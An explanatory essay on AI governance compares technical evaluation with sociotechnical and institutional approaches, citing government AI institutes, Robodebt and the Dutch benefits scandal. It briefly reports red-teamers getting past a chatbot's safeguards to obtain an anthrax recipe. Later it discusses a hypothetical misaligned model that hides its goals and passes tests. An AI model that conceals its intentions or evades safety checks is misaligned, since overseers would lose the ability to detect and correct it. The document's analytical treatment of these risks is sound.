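# Should AI governance be a change of culture across government and society, or a technical specialism?

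## What is the claim, and who governs AI now?

AI governance is the laws, rules, institutions and habits that determine how people build, release and use artificial intelligence. It includes statutes such as the European Union's AI Act, companies' promises to governments, state laboratories that test AI models, and the routines by which a hospital or tax office decides whether to rely on software. People in the field disagree about what sort of work this is. Some think safety has to become part of how governments, companies and civil society (charities, unions, churches, professional bodies, campaigns) do their ordinary work, and that the public and experts from outside engineering have to take part. Others think governing AI consists of measurement, testing and enforcement, most of which needs engineers.

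The engineers' share of the work is called technical AI governance. It covers testing models, monitoring systems in use, and finding ways to verify that companies have done what they promised. Its main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Four specialists asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to ask it thousands of questions until it produced a recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute reports such findings to the companies, which try to fix the faults. This work requires expertise in machine learning.

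A sociotechnical approach treats a technology and the people, rules and organisations around it as one system. On this view, the anthrax test covers only part of the danger, because the outcome also depends on who can reach the model, what the company does with the finding, and whether anyone checks. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, a reading list from a research institute, points to the idea's long history in safety engineering, where the discipline of system safety treats safety as a property of the whole system rather than of its separate parts.

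People disagree about what "safety" means, and the definition affects who counts as an expert. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compared two American policy documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights calls for audits and limits on data use, and counts discrimination among the harms to prevent. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, dealt mainly with models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds a similar tension among researchers. The simplest definition of the field covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, yet people in the field tend to describe their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems. If the harm is a benefits system that wrongly refuses claims, caseworkers and lawyers know things that engineers do not.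 If a model helps someone build a weapon, biologists and security specialists have much of the relevant knowledge. The broad definition is fairer for weighing the dispute, because the narrow one settles part of it in advance.

### Three claims in one

The case for a change of culture contains three claims: that AI's safety depends on institutional culture, on public participation, and on non-technical expertise. Any one could be true while the others are false. For example, a company might have excellent habits of reporting danger but never consult the public, and a government might consult the public at length while its officials hide bad news.

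Each claim also has a weaker version, that engineering is not enough, and a stronger one, that engineering should not lead. In the stronger version, someone else sets the priorities, controls the budget and makes the final decisions. Evidence for the weaker version does not by itself support the stronger, just as surgeons' need for sterile instruments does not show that the sterilising department should run the hospital.

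Institutional culture means the shared assumptions, incentives and habits that shape what people in an organisation notice, report and do. Safety culture is the part that determines how the organisation treats danger, bad news and dissent. The weak form of the culture claim is that a test does little good if the employee who sees an alarming result keeps quiet, or if the manager who hears of it releases the product anyway. This would be doubtful if organisations that punish bad news had no more accidents than those that welcome it, given similar equipment and procedures, or if programmes that improved culture did not change accident rates. The strong form is that institutional reform should come before technical work and direct it. One policy that fits the strong form is mainstreaming, which makes a concern part of every department's ordinary work instead of giving it to one specialist unit.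 The strong form would be less plausible if accidents fell mainly because of engineering changes that worked whatever the staff believed, or if departments with a general duty and no specialists stopped carrying out that duty.

Public participation is any arrangement that gives people outside government and industry a part in a decision. In a citizens' assembly, the best-known form, a group chosen by lot to reflect the population hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. The claim at issue here is that decisions about AI turn out safer, or serve people better, when the public has a part in them. Some people support participation for a democratic reason instead, because they think the public has a right to a say, and accident records could not refute that view.

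One argument for it comes from inside technical AI safety. César Valenzuela and Jacqueline Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, reconstruct it from a talk at Stanford in November 2023 by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT computer scientist who had developed the argument with Simon Zhuang. Suppose that a person's welfare depends on $n$ independent features of the world, $U(s_1, \dots, s_n)$, and that a machine can optimise only a proxy, $\tilde{U}(s_1, \dots, s_k)$ with $k < n$, perhaps because the other features are hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, under mild assumptions, a machine that pushes the proxy far enough leaves the person arbitrarily badly off by her own measure, because it increases the features in the proxy by running down the others.

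The same mathematics applies if each feature stands for what a different person cares about. Anyone whose feature the proxy omits then ends up worse off than before, which is much worse than missing out on a benefit. Some of the audience doubted that the features are independent in real systems, and without independence the conclusion may fail. Even where the theorem holds, it shows only that the objective must include everyone's interests, which a good survey or a conscientious engineer might achieve without people taking part in person.

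The participation claim would lose support if assemblies only repeated what experts had already advised, or if their advice differed but led to no better results. In the strong form of the claim, the public sets the terms and engineers carry them out. That form would fail if lay panels could state aims but could not choose among the tests, thresholds and penalties needed to put those aims into effect.

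Non-technical expertise differs from participation. A labour lawyer contributes trained knowledge, while a citizen chosen by lot for an assembly needs no particular training and might happen to be a programmer. The weak form of the expertise claim is that lawyers, social scientists, clinicians and officials know things about how AI does harm that engineers do not. If reviews by mixed teams found no more faults than reviews by engineers alone, that would count against it. The strong form is that such people should be in charge, as when a philosopher chaired the Warnock Committee, Britain's inquiry into in vitro fertilisation. Cases in which non-technical leaders misread or overrode sound technical findings and harm followed would count against the strong form.

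### Where the dispute began

The argument in its present form dates largely from 2023, when governments began to put serious money into AI safety. Britain had just given £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute, when *Science* published *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial by Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. They pointed out that the large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that the field's prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI.

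Lazar's other statements suggest the weak claim, although that one sounds strong. *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* criticizes "a narrow technical approach" and calls for more work that sets AI's risks within the broader systems around it. Valenzuela and Harding report that at the Stanford workshop he called for deep technical work and an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. This would give the study of institutions equal standing with engineering, but it leaves open which should lead.

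Verity Harding advised Britain's deputy prime minister and then worked for many years as global head of policy at Google DeepMind. Her book *AI Needs You* (2024) takes the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the internet as precedents for AI, and rejects the usual comparison with the atomic bomb. From these histories she argues that democratically chosen values can guide AI towards peaceful ends, accepted limits, purpose ahead of profit, and public trust. She concludes that the future of AI "cannot be left only to those building it". The word "only" makes this claim weak too, and hard to deny. Whether her three histories support anything stronger depends partly on how she chose them, since an author looking for encouraging precedents will tend to pass over cases where the public took part and the policy went badly.

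Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at UCLA, and four collaborators studied the culture of AI safety specialists. They describe the field as an epistemic culture, a community with its own terminology, source texts and claims to knowledge. The field has close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future.

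Valenzuela and Harding set out four mechanisms that, according to Ahmed, hold the community together. The first combines online forums, which store the community's knowledge, with careers advisers, who steer newcomers into the community. One of these forums, the AI Alignment Forum, admits only contributors whom its moderators judge to be expert, so it functions partly as an academic journal. The second is forecasts of rapid progress, which give people a reason to do the research and attract recruits, especially when progress is faster than forecast. The third is the research itself, much of it from AI companies and from non-profits that effective altruists fund. The fourth, which Ahmed ranked as least important, is prize competitions, which attract outsiders to the field's problems.

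Later reporting supports this picture. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces AI safety funding to a small circle of donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, had given more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI since January 2024. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons safety researchers gave him for not publishing in academic venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

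The field's conclusions may still be right, and a closed circle can work faster, which is useful where models change every few months. But Ahmed and colleagues give a reason to expect that errors shared by the whole circle will last longer than they would elsewhere. Unexpectedly, this supports the culture claim in the case of the people who do the measuring.

### Do engineers run the field?

The history of AI safety is one reason to doubt that the field belongs to engineers, which people assume when they demand that engineers make room for others. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), trace AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reasoned about machines far more capable than people. Engineers later turned their worries into a technical agenda, notably in a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

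Roytburg and Miller's study is mainly about another division, between research on AI safety (control of capable systems, deception by models, catastrophe) and research on AI ethics (bias, accountability, harm that is already happening). They searched 102,329 papers, from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to discard false matches, and kept 6,442 papers. They scored each paper by dividing its safety matches by all its matches, so 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics and anything between means mixed. They scored authors in the same way from their papers. Their co-authorship map covers the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the set.

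On that map, 83.1% of collaborations stay within a group. Differences in how much people publish don't fully explain the separation. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connect, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Another of their headline results is much weaker. Their abstract says 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the camps. In the results, the figure is for authors, with 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps running through the best-connected 5%. With shuffled labels the share was still 86.4%, so most of the concentration comes from the usual pattern in research of a few busy people writing with many others, and very little comes from the divide. Just over half the authors on the map also count as mixed, though a single stray keyword is enough for that label.

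The study cannot show whether the quarrel between safety and ethics is one between engineers and everyone else, as people sometimes assume, because all twelve venues are computing conferences. Nine of them cover machine learning or language processing in general. An ethics paper there might measure a language model's bias against women, and a safety paper its tendency to deceive, but the researchers in both fields write code. Civil servants, trade unionists and most lawyers who work on AI publish elsewhere or not at all, so the study would not detect a gap between them and engineers.

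The two camps disagree mostly about which harms deserve attention. Ethics researchers complain that work on speculative catastrophes draws money and talent away from helping people whom AI already hurts. The other camp does raise an engineering objection, that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes in how anyone trains a model.

Job counts bear more directly on the question. In 2022 about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 100 on non-technical work such as policy research and advocacy. By September 2025 the estimates were about 600 and 500, which raises the non-technical share from a quarter to 45%. These figures are rough, because they rest on a list of organisations and on estimates from their websites, and they miss researchers whose employers do not advertise an interest in safety. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put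 its technical staff at about 18, where the list had 10. The list counted 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. The labels also describe kinds of work, not the training of the people who do it, and the line between them is blurred. Epoch AI, which forecasts AI progress, has 5 people on the technical list and 20 on the non-technical one. Still, the errors would have to be large and mostly in one direction for technical workers to outnumber non-technical ones by three to one, as they did in 2022.

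### Who staffs the government bodies

Public bodies are a better test of who has authority than numbers of jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest of its kind. It has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, a job advertisement of June 2026. (A month earlier, The New York Times put the total at roughly 100, close to the number of technical staff alone.) Two people lead the institute as equals. A Chief Research Officer directs the science, and a Director runs policy, national security and operations. Candidates for Director needed a strong understanding of AI systems and their security risks, or a proven ability to gain that expertise quickly.

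UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser on technology and founder of a consumer start-up, had been appointed director. He replaced an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also has a background in governance, having led OpenAI's governance team, according to the institute's website. Engineers therefore share the institute's leadership with people from other backgrounds, but the institute does not govern in the ordinary sense. It has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models.

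The American counterpart, part of the federal standards agency NIST, was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, calls the division tiny and puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. The think tank IFP estimated that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and a well-equipped one $84 million. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) proposed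 raising the agency's spending on the centre from $11 million to $28 million.

Its leaders have had scientific credentials but have held the job only briefly. Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher, lost the directorship in April 2026 after four days, according to a letter that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, sent to the Commerce Secretary that August. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised Burns used to work for the AI company Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Fall left the centre within months, and the Commerce Department told CyberScoop that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would act as head. By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

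Authority has meanwhile moved towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, said in October that three senior officials of the centre would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An episode earlier in the year suggests that the technical staff had little influence even before that. The Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The centre had apparently tested one of them days before it went offline, and Fall had briefings on what it could do. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the evaluations had little influence. The outcome came from a contest among people with influence over the president, including the investor David Sacks, the Treasury Secretary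 Scott Bessent and the chief of staff Susie Wiles, whom Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes as a veteran political strategist.

So engineers are already not in charge of AI governance in Washington. This weakens the case for blaming the state of AI governance on engineers' dominance, but it does little to support the other side either. The people who made the decisions were not members of the public, and nobody chose them for expertise in how institutions fail.

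The EU's AI Office is the only one of the three bodies with legal powers over developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, and it can require information and, where necessary, access to the models. It has more than 140 staff, according to a Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Over 40 of them work in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The European Commission describes the whole office as a mix of technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists, economists and administrators.

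The EU AI Office took a long time to fill its senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office had attracted good researchers, but that key leadership roles were vacant, including the head of the safety unit and the lead scientific adviser. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that it took about eighteen months to fill the safety post, which went to an official with two decades in digital policy. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* names the scientific adviser as Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. A scientific panel of sixty independent experts, whose experience ranges from engineering and technical auditing to societal impact, also advises the office, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent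 expert support* (2026). The two units that do most of the enforcing, one for compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models, had 71 people between them when the powers took effect, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027.

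## Does an AI system's safety depend on the institution that uses it?

The technical staff in London, Washington and Brussels mostly study models, but many system safety engineers think it is a mistake to call a model itself safe or unsafe. Their discipline developed in the twentieth century as machines and the organisations running them became more complex. One of its main findings is that accidents often happen while every part is working properly. If that holds for AI, even a perfect test of a model would not settle whether the system is safe. The weak form of the culture claim, that engineering is not enough, would then be hard to reject.

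### Accidents without a broken part

The argument starts from losses, which are outcomes people have decided must not happen, such as a death or a wrongly stopped benefit. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Two aircraft flying too close together are in a hazardous state even if both land safely. Safety engineers look for such states and try to redesign the system so that it cannot enter them. Where that is impossible, they add controls that bring the system out of them.

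Most engineering checks test whether each part of a system meets its specification. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) explains why such tests alone cannot establish safety (AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases). A specification covers the conditions that somebody foresaw, but little of what happens when parts interact. A safety claim is that none of the foreseen states the whole system can reach is a loss. Showing that each part meets its specification proves this only if someone derived the specifications from the losses to be avoided and understood the interactions correctly. Safety engineers therefore call safety an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the combination of parts.

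In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025) of Delft University of Technology uses the same reasoning to criticise the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote ahead of the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The report defines an AI system's safety as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe argues that this confuses safety with reliability, and that a system can have either without the other. In the hands of a government that persecutes a minority, facial recognition that never makes a mistake is more dangerous than one that does. Weather models are often wrong, yet aviation uses them safely because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. This works only if somebody can see that the forecast is wrong while there is still time to act.

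Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because safety requirements come from a context of use and a general-purpose model has no particular one. He adds that its developers cannot fully explain how it works, so cannot say what it will do in a context they have not tried. His conclusion goes further than these premises allow. If nobody can judge a model's safety without a context, then "this model is safe" is an incomplete claim rather than a false one. A rope maker cannot promise that a rope is safe for every purpose, but she can publish its breaking load, and some ropes are too rotten for any purpose. Dobbe's practical advice is easier to accept. Where lives depend on the result, he suggests, it may be better to use a simpler system that engineers can analyse.

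### Six lessons from disasters

Kroll and colleagues support the argument with six lessons that investigators have repeatedly drawn from past disasters. They think AI developers have not learned these lessons.

Organisations often misjudge a risk that some of their own people understand. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but because of pressure at NASA and its contractor, the launch went ahead. Something similar happened with an American AI model that selected patients for extra care. Its developers used past spending on patients to measure how ill they were. Black patients spend far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been explicitly concerned about bias.

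Incentives can turn safety work into a formality. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed much of the safety work on a new subsystem of its 737 MAX and argued to regulators that the subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues see the same pattern in AI companies where internal targets reward releases and growth but safety reviewers have no veto.

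Organisations that are always in a hurry erode their safety margins. The American submarine USS Scorpion was lost in 1968 after the Navy cut safety-critical work from an overhaul to get it back to sea sooner, though the cause of the sinking is still disputed and the missed work may not have been to blame. AI developers also work in a hurry. They talk of a race, replace their models every few months, and release trial versions that other businesses then build on.

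Staff hide bad news where managers do not want it. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's stress test showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, testified that the company systematically ignored its researchers' findings about the effect of Instagram's algorithms on teenage girls.

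Chernobyl is the main example of safe parts in an unsafe system. Kroll and colleagues trace the accident to an engineering culture that let people run the reactor in ways its designers had not intended. The control rods worked as designed, but in the state the reactor had reached, inserting them briefly raised the power. AI developers likewise assume that safe parts make a safe system when they surround a model with filters and treat good scores for both as proof that the product is safe.

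The last lesson is that organisations tend to blame whoever was nearest to a failure. After Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, the pilots received much of the blame, though the problem was how they and the automation worked together. When an Uber test car killed a person pushing a bicycle in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The car's software had also failed to recognise the victim, and people who watch a machine that usually works soon stop paying close attention. Hospitals put nurses in a similar position when they ask them to catch a chatbot's errors.

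These histories are limited as evidence because every case is a disaster. Investigators of disasters nearly always find haste, pressure and ignored warnings. They would probably find the same in many organisations that never had an accident, but Kroll and colleagues don't make that comparison. Chernobyl also appears under three of the six headings in their summary, which suggests that the lessons overlap and that a detailed enough case will illustrate almost any of them. The histories do show that accidents can happen this way, but not how often they do or whether managers can deliberately create a better culture.

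Large internet companies keep their services running with a method called site reliability engineering. A team agrees in advance how much a service may fail, and delays new features if it fails more than that. Executives can overrule the limit, but they must then go through a formal review. Kroll and colleagues point out that this works because leaders committed to the limit before anyone knew which launch it would delay. It also works because downtime loses these companies money and damages their reputation. Where the harm falls on other people, Kroll and colleagues think regulation may have to supply the motive.

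### A correct sum and a false debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of the argument because its technical core was simple and involved no machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used it to look for people who had earned more than they declared while receiving benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the procedure. The department took a person's pay for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. It compared that figure with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits, and asked them to explain any gap. If they could not, it demanded repayment.

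Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. To simplify the real rules, suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. On the averaged figures, she was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. This produces a false debt of 13 × A$500, or A$6,500, out of the A$7,150 she received, even though her reports and the tax records were accurate and the computer divided correctly.

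More generally, let $Y$ be the year's pay, $y_i$ the income in fortnight $i$, $t$ the rate at which the benefit falls, and $B$ the set of fortnights on benefits. The alleged debt is roughly

$$D = t \sum_{i \in B} \max\left(0,\; \frac{Y}{26} - y_i\right).$$

$D$ is zero for someone with the same income all year, and it grows with the difference between her good months and her bad ones. People tend to claim benefits because their income has dropped, so the method was most wrong about the people the department used it on. Peter Whiteford, who analysed official data for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, reported on Austaxpolicy that among recipients with earnings, under 3% of those on youth payments and around 5% of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over a financial year. Deanna Amato, whose test case in 2019 led the government to admit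 that the scheme was unlawful, was in nearly the same position as the woman in the example. She had worked full-time for half the tax year and then stopped to study.

Officials used income averaging before Robodebt. According to an official summary of the Royal Commission's findings, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, they used it rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence that the pay was regular. With that evidence, the method was legitimate. Robodebt used the same calculation without that check, making it a clear example of how a calculation's safety can depend on the procedure around it.

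The Federal Court of Australia found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some went without food, and some took their own lives. The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026.

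### Who knew

Officials had the essential facts before the scheme began. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. The same year, the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with debts its staff had calculated by hand and found that just over 95% differed. The department went ahead with the scheme despite this evaluation.

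According to the summary, when Social Services objected that averaging would need new legislation, officials at Human Services removed the word from the proposal. In March 2015 ministers approved a version containing the promise of "no change to how income is assessed". The Royal Commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew this was misleading and stayed silent, though she called her silence an oversight. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns with her superiors in 2016 and wrote to Campbell in January 2017, without effect. When the Ombudsman investigated that year, officials at Social Services withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with a false explanation. The Ombudsman reported that the scheme complied with the law, and it ran for two more years.

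APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes the preface to the Royal Commission's report, which describes "dishonesty and collusion" and names four oversight bodies that failed to hinder the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later took a narrower view of individual guilt. In March 2026 it found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had deliberately misled Social Services officials in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had deliberately misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four others of corrupt conduct, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister at the time of the proposal and later prime minister. It considered much of the remaining conduct serious maladministration, and blamed a rushed timetable, unreasonable pressure on staff, and a compliance branch that was profoundly ignorant of benefits law.

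This case supports the system safety argument and the weak culture claim. More testing would have added little, since the department already had a test result showing that the method was unsound. Lawyers and frontline staff also saw the fault, which supports the use of non-technical expertise. There is less support for the stronger claim that reform of the culture should come first. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought the most obvious remedy was a rule that no such proposal should go to ministers unless an independent lawyer has given a written opinion that it is legal. Such a rule would protect people whatever the department's culture.

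This safeguard depends on the lawyer's independence, however. In 2017 one of the lawyers behind the 2014 advice wrote a second opinion that supported averaging, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that pressure from a colleague had influenced it. The Commission's 57 recommendations cover both formal rules and working habits. They include publishing the rules behind automated decisions, creating a body to audit those decisions, consulting frontline staff when designing new programmes, and giving staff better ways to report problems.

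### The Dutch benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal looks superficially similar. During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back their childcare subsidies, which ruined many families. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Here too, superiors ignored a memo from one of the authority's own lawyers, who warned in 2017 that it had treated parents wrongly.

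From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a risk model trained on past cases to choose which applications its staff should check. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory. Part of the fault was therefore in the model itself. An auditor could have found it by giving the model pairs of applications that differed only in nationality, without knowing anything about how the tax office worked.

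The cases also differed in law. Robodebt was unlawful from the start, but until 2019 the highest Dutch administrative court accepted the authority's practice of reclaiming a whole year's subsidy for a small error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. An independent lawyer asked for an opinion, which was the Australian remedy, would probably have found the Dutch practice lawful.

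Correcting the model would not have been enough either. Suppose engineers had removed nationality and every trace of it from the scores, but the authority had kept checking the same number of families and punishing small errors in the same way. Roughly as many parents would have lost everything, though the losses would have been spread more evenly between Dutch and foreign citizens. Investigations of particular childcare agencies also brought many families under suspicion without using a risk score. Preventing families' ruin therefore required changing the rules and how officials applied them, in addition to the technical repair needed to address the discrimination.

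### Dangers that go with the model

Both scandals concern administrative systems already in use, where an official could have stopped the process at any time and looked at the file. Kroll and colleagues draw a broader conclusion and refuse to treat AI as a possible disaster in its own right or to start from hypothetical machines, particularly where this distracts people from how harm arises in real systems. Many people who work on catastrophic risk answer that some dangers come from the model itself and would remain however well run the institution using it.

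Dangerous abilities are the easier case. The British team that got an anthrax recipe out of a chatbot showed that the model contained the knowledge and that its safeguards failed. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, so anyone who steals it, or downloads it after the developer publishes it, gets the ability without the institution's precautions. Such abilities already exist, so they can't be dismissed as hypothetical.

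Misaligned goals are a harder problem for the system safety view. Suppose training has produced a model that pursues a goal its developers did not intend, but behaves well whenever it is tested. Even if the company's staff are honest and its managers welcome bad news, the staff have none to report because the tests find nothing wrong. A good safety culture moves information from the people who have it to the people who decide, but here nobody has it, whereas at Robodebt it was in the memo. The healthcare model is a small example of the same difficulty, without deception. Its developers cared about bias but still chose the wrong measure of illness, and a kinder hospital using the same model would have underestimated how ill the same patients were. Kroll and colleagues fairly count this as a failure to perceive risk, but the developers failed to perceive a fault in the model's objective.

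Defenders of system safety reasonably reply that a recipe for a weapon hurts nobody until a person obtains the ingredients, makes the weapon and uses it, and that other people can intervene at each stage. A model with bad goals can act only through the accounts, money and machines that somebody has connected it to. People also decide whether to train a model, how well to guard its file and whether to publish it. Kroll and colleagues ask what use a security test is if a company's leaders routinely release products that fail it. On this view, a thief who steals the model and the company's security staff are also parts of the system, and the danger still comes from how the parts interact.

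The reply is correct, but it makes the claim much less informative. If the system includes everyone who might hold the file, all safety is system safety by definition, and the argument no longer helps anyone decide where to put the effort. System safety's own rule for that decision is that engineers should remove a hazard where they can and manage it only where they cannot. For this hazard, the rule favours work on the model, because there would be less to fear from thieves if developers could build a model that did not contain the anthrax recipe.

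Controls outside the model also depend on someone noticing the error in time, as in Dobbe's example of the weather forecast. Forecasting software does not conceal its mistakes, and a pilot who meets an unexpected storm can usually fly round it. A model that hid its intentions would keep people from noticing, and noticing comes too late once a recipe is published, because nobody can recall it. Kroll and colleagues grant that properties such as alignment and robustness are necessary for responsible design, but object that developers treat them as sufficient.

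That concession brings the two sides closer than their language suggests. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) describes a position between them, "full-stack alignment", which holds that the model, the organisation that runs it and the wider institutions all have to serve the public's values. These requirements are sensible, but they come with no guidance on which to tackle first when money is short.

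One test is to imagine the same model in a better institution. Robodebt's averaging would have been harmless, because careful officials would have asked for payslips. Most of the Dutch harm would also have been avoided, though the scores would still have been biased. A nurse using a chatbot is much safer with enough time and authority to overrule it. The system safety argument is convincing for harms like these, which come from relying on a system in a particular setting. It applies to most government uses of AI in deciding who gets a benefit or a visit from an inspector.

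A better institution would make much less difference if a model can help someone make a weapon and its file is already public. It also couldn't be confident about a model that conceals its goals, though it could limit the damage by giving that model less access. In both cases, the developer matters most, before release, while it can still change the model or decide not to publish it. The lessons about hurry, incentives and bad news apply fully to the developer, but its staff also need a way to find out what the model can do and what its goals are, which they can't learn just by being candid with each other.

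## What can only technical specialists contribute?

Assessing a model's capabilities before release is engineering work, and lawmakers have often assumed that engineers already know how to do it. For the position paper *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) picked out passages in EU, US and Chinese policy documents that relied on technical tools, and compared them with what researchers could do at the time. Many of the passages called for tests or safeguards that did not exist.

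### Rules that nobody could check

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art tools. But a wide range of risks had no evaluation yet, and researchers were unsure whether the existing evaluations measured the right thing. The Act also presumes that a model needs extra scrutiny if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and developers must notify the European Commission when a model passes that threshold. Nobody outside a company could verify whether it was training a large model, so the rule relied on developers to come forward.

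The American and Chinese documents also set goals that the available techniques could not reliably meet. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed agencies to protect privacy with the technical tools available, but researchers could get language models to reveal personal information from their training data, and there was no robust defence against this. China's rules on recommendation algorithms required providers to stop "negative information" from spreading. Developers could train a model towards chosen values, but the model did not always follow them, and users found ways round them.

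As of late 2026, some of these gaps have narrowed, most clearly in tests for dangerous abilities. The AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 leading systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. Tests of how models treat their users are less advanced. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, writes in *Building technology to drive AI governance* that there are no good public measures of deception, flattery, or a chatbot's tendency to reinforce delusions. He adds that methods of accounting for computing power are still at an early stage.

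Policymakers were once enthusiastic about watermarks, hidden signals that would identify a text or picture as the work of AI. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, said it was still uncertain whether anyone could build a watermark that a determined person could not remove. Rewording may be enough to remove one from text. One gap closed because Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, which left no rule to enforce.

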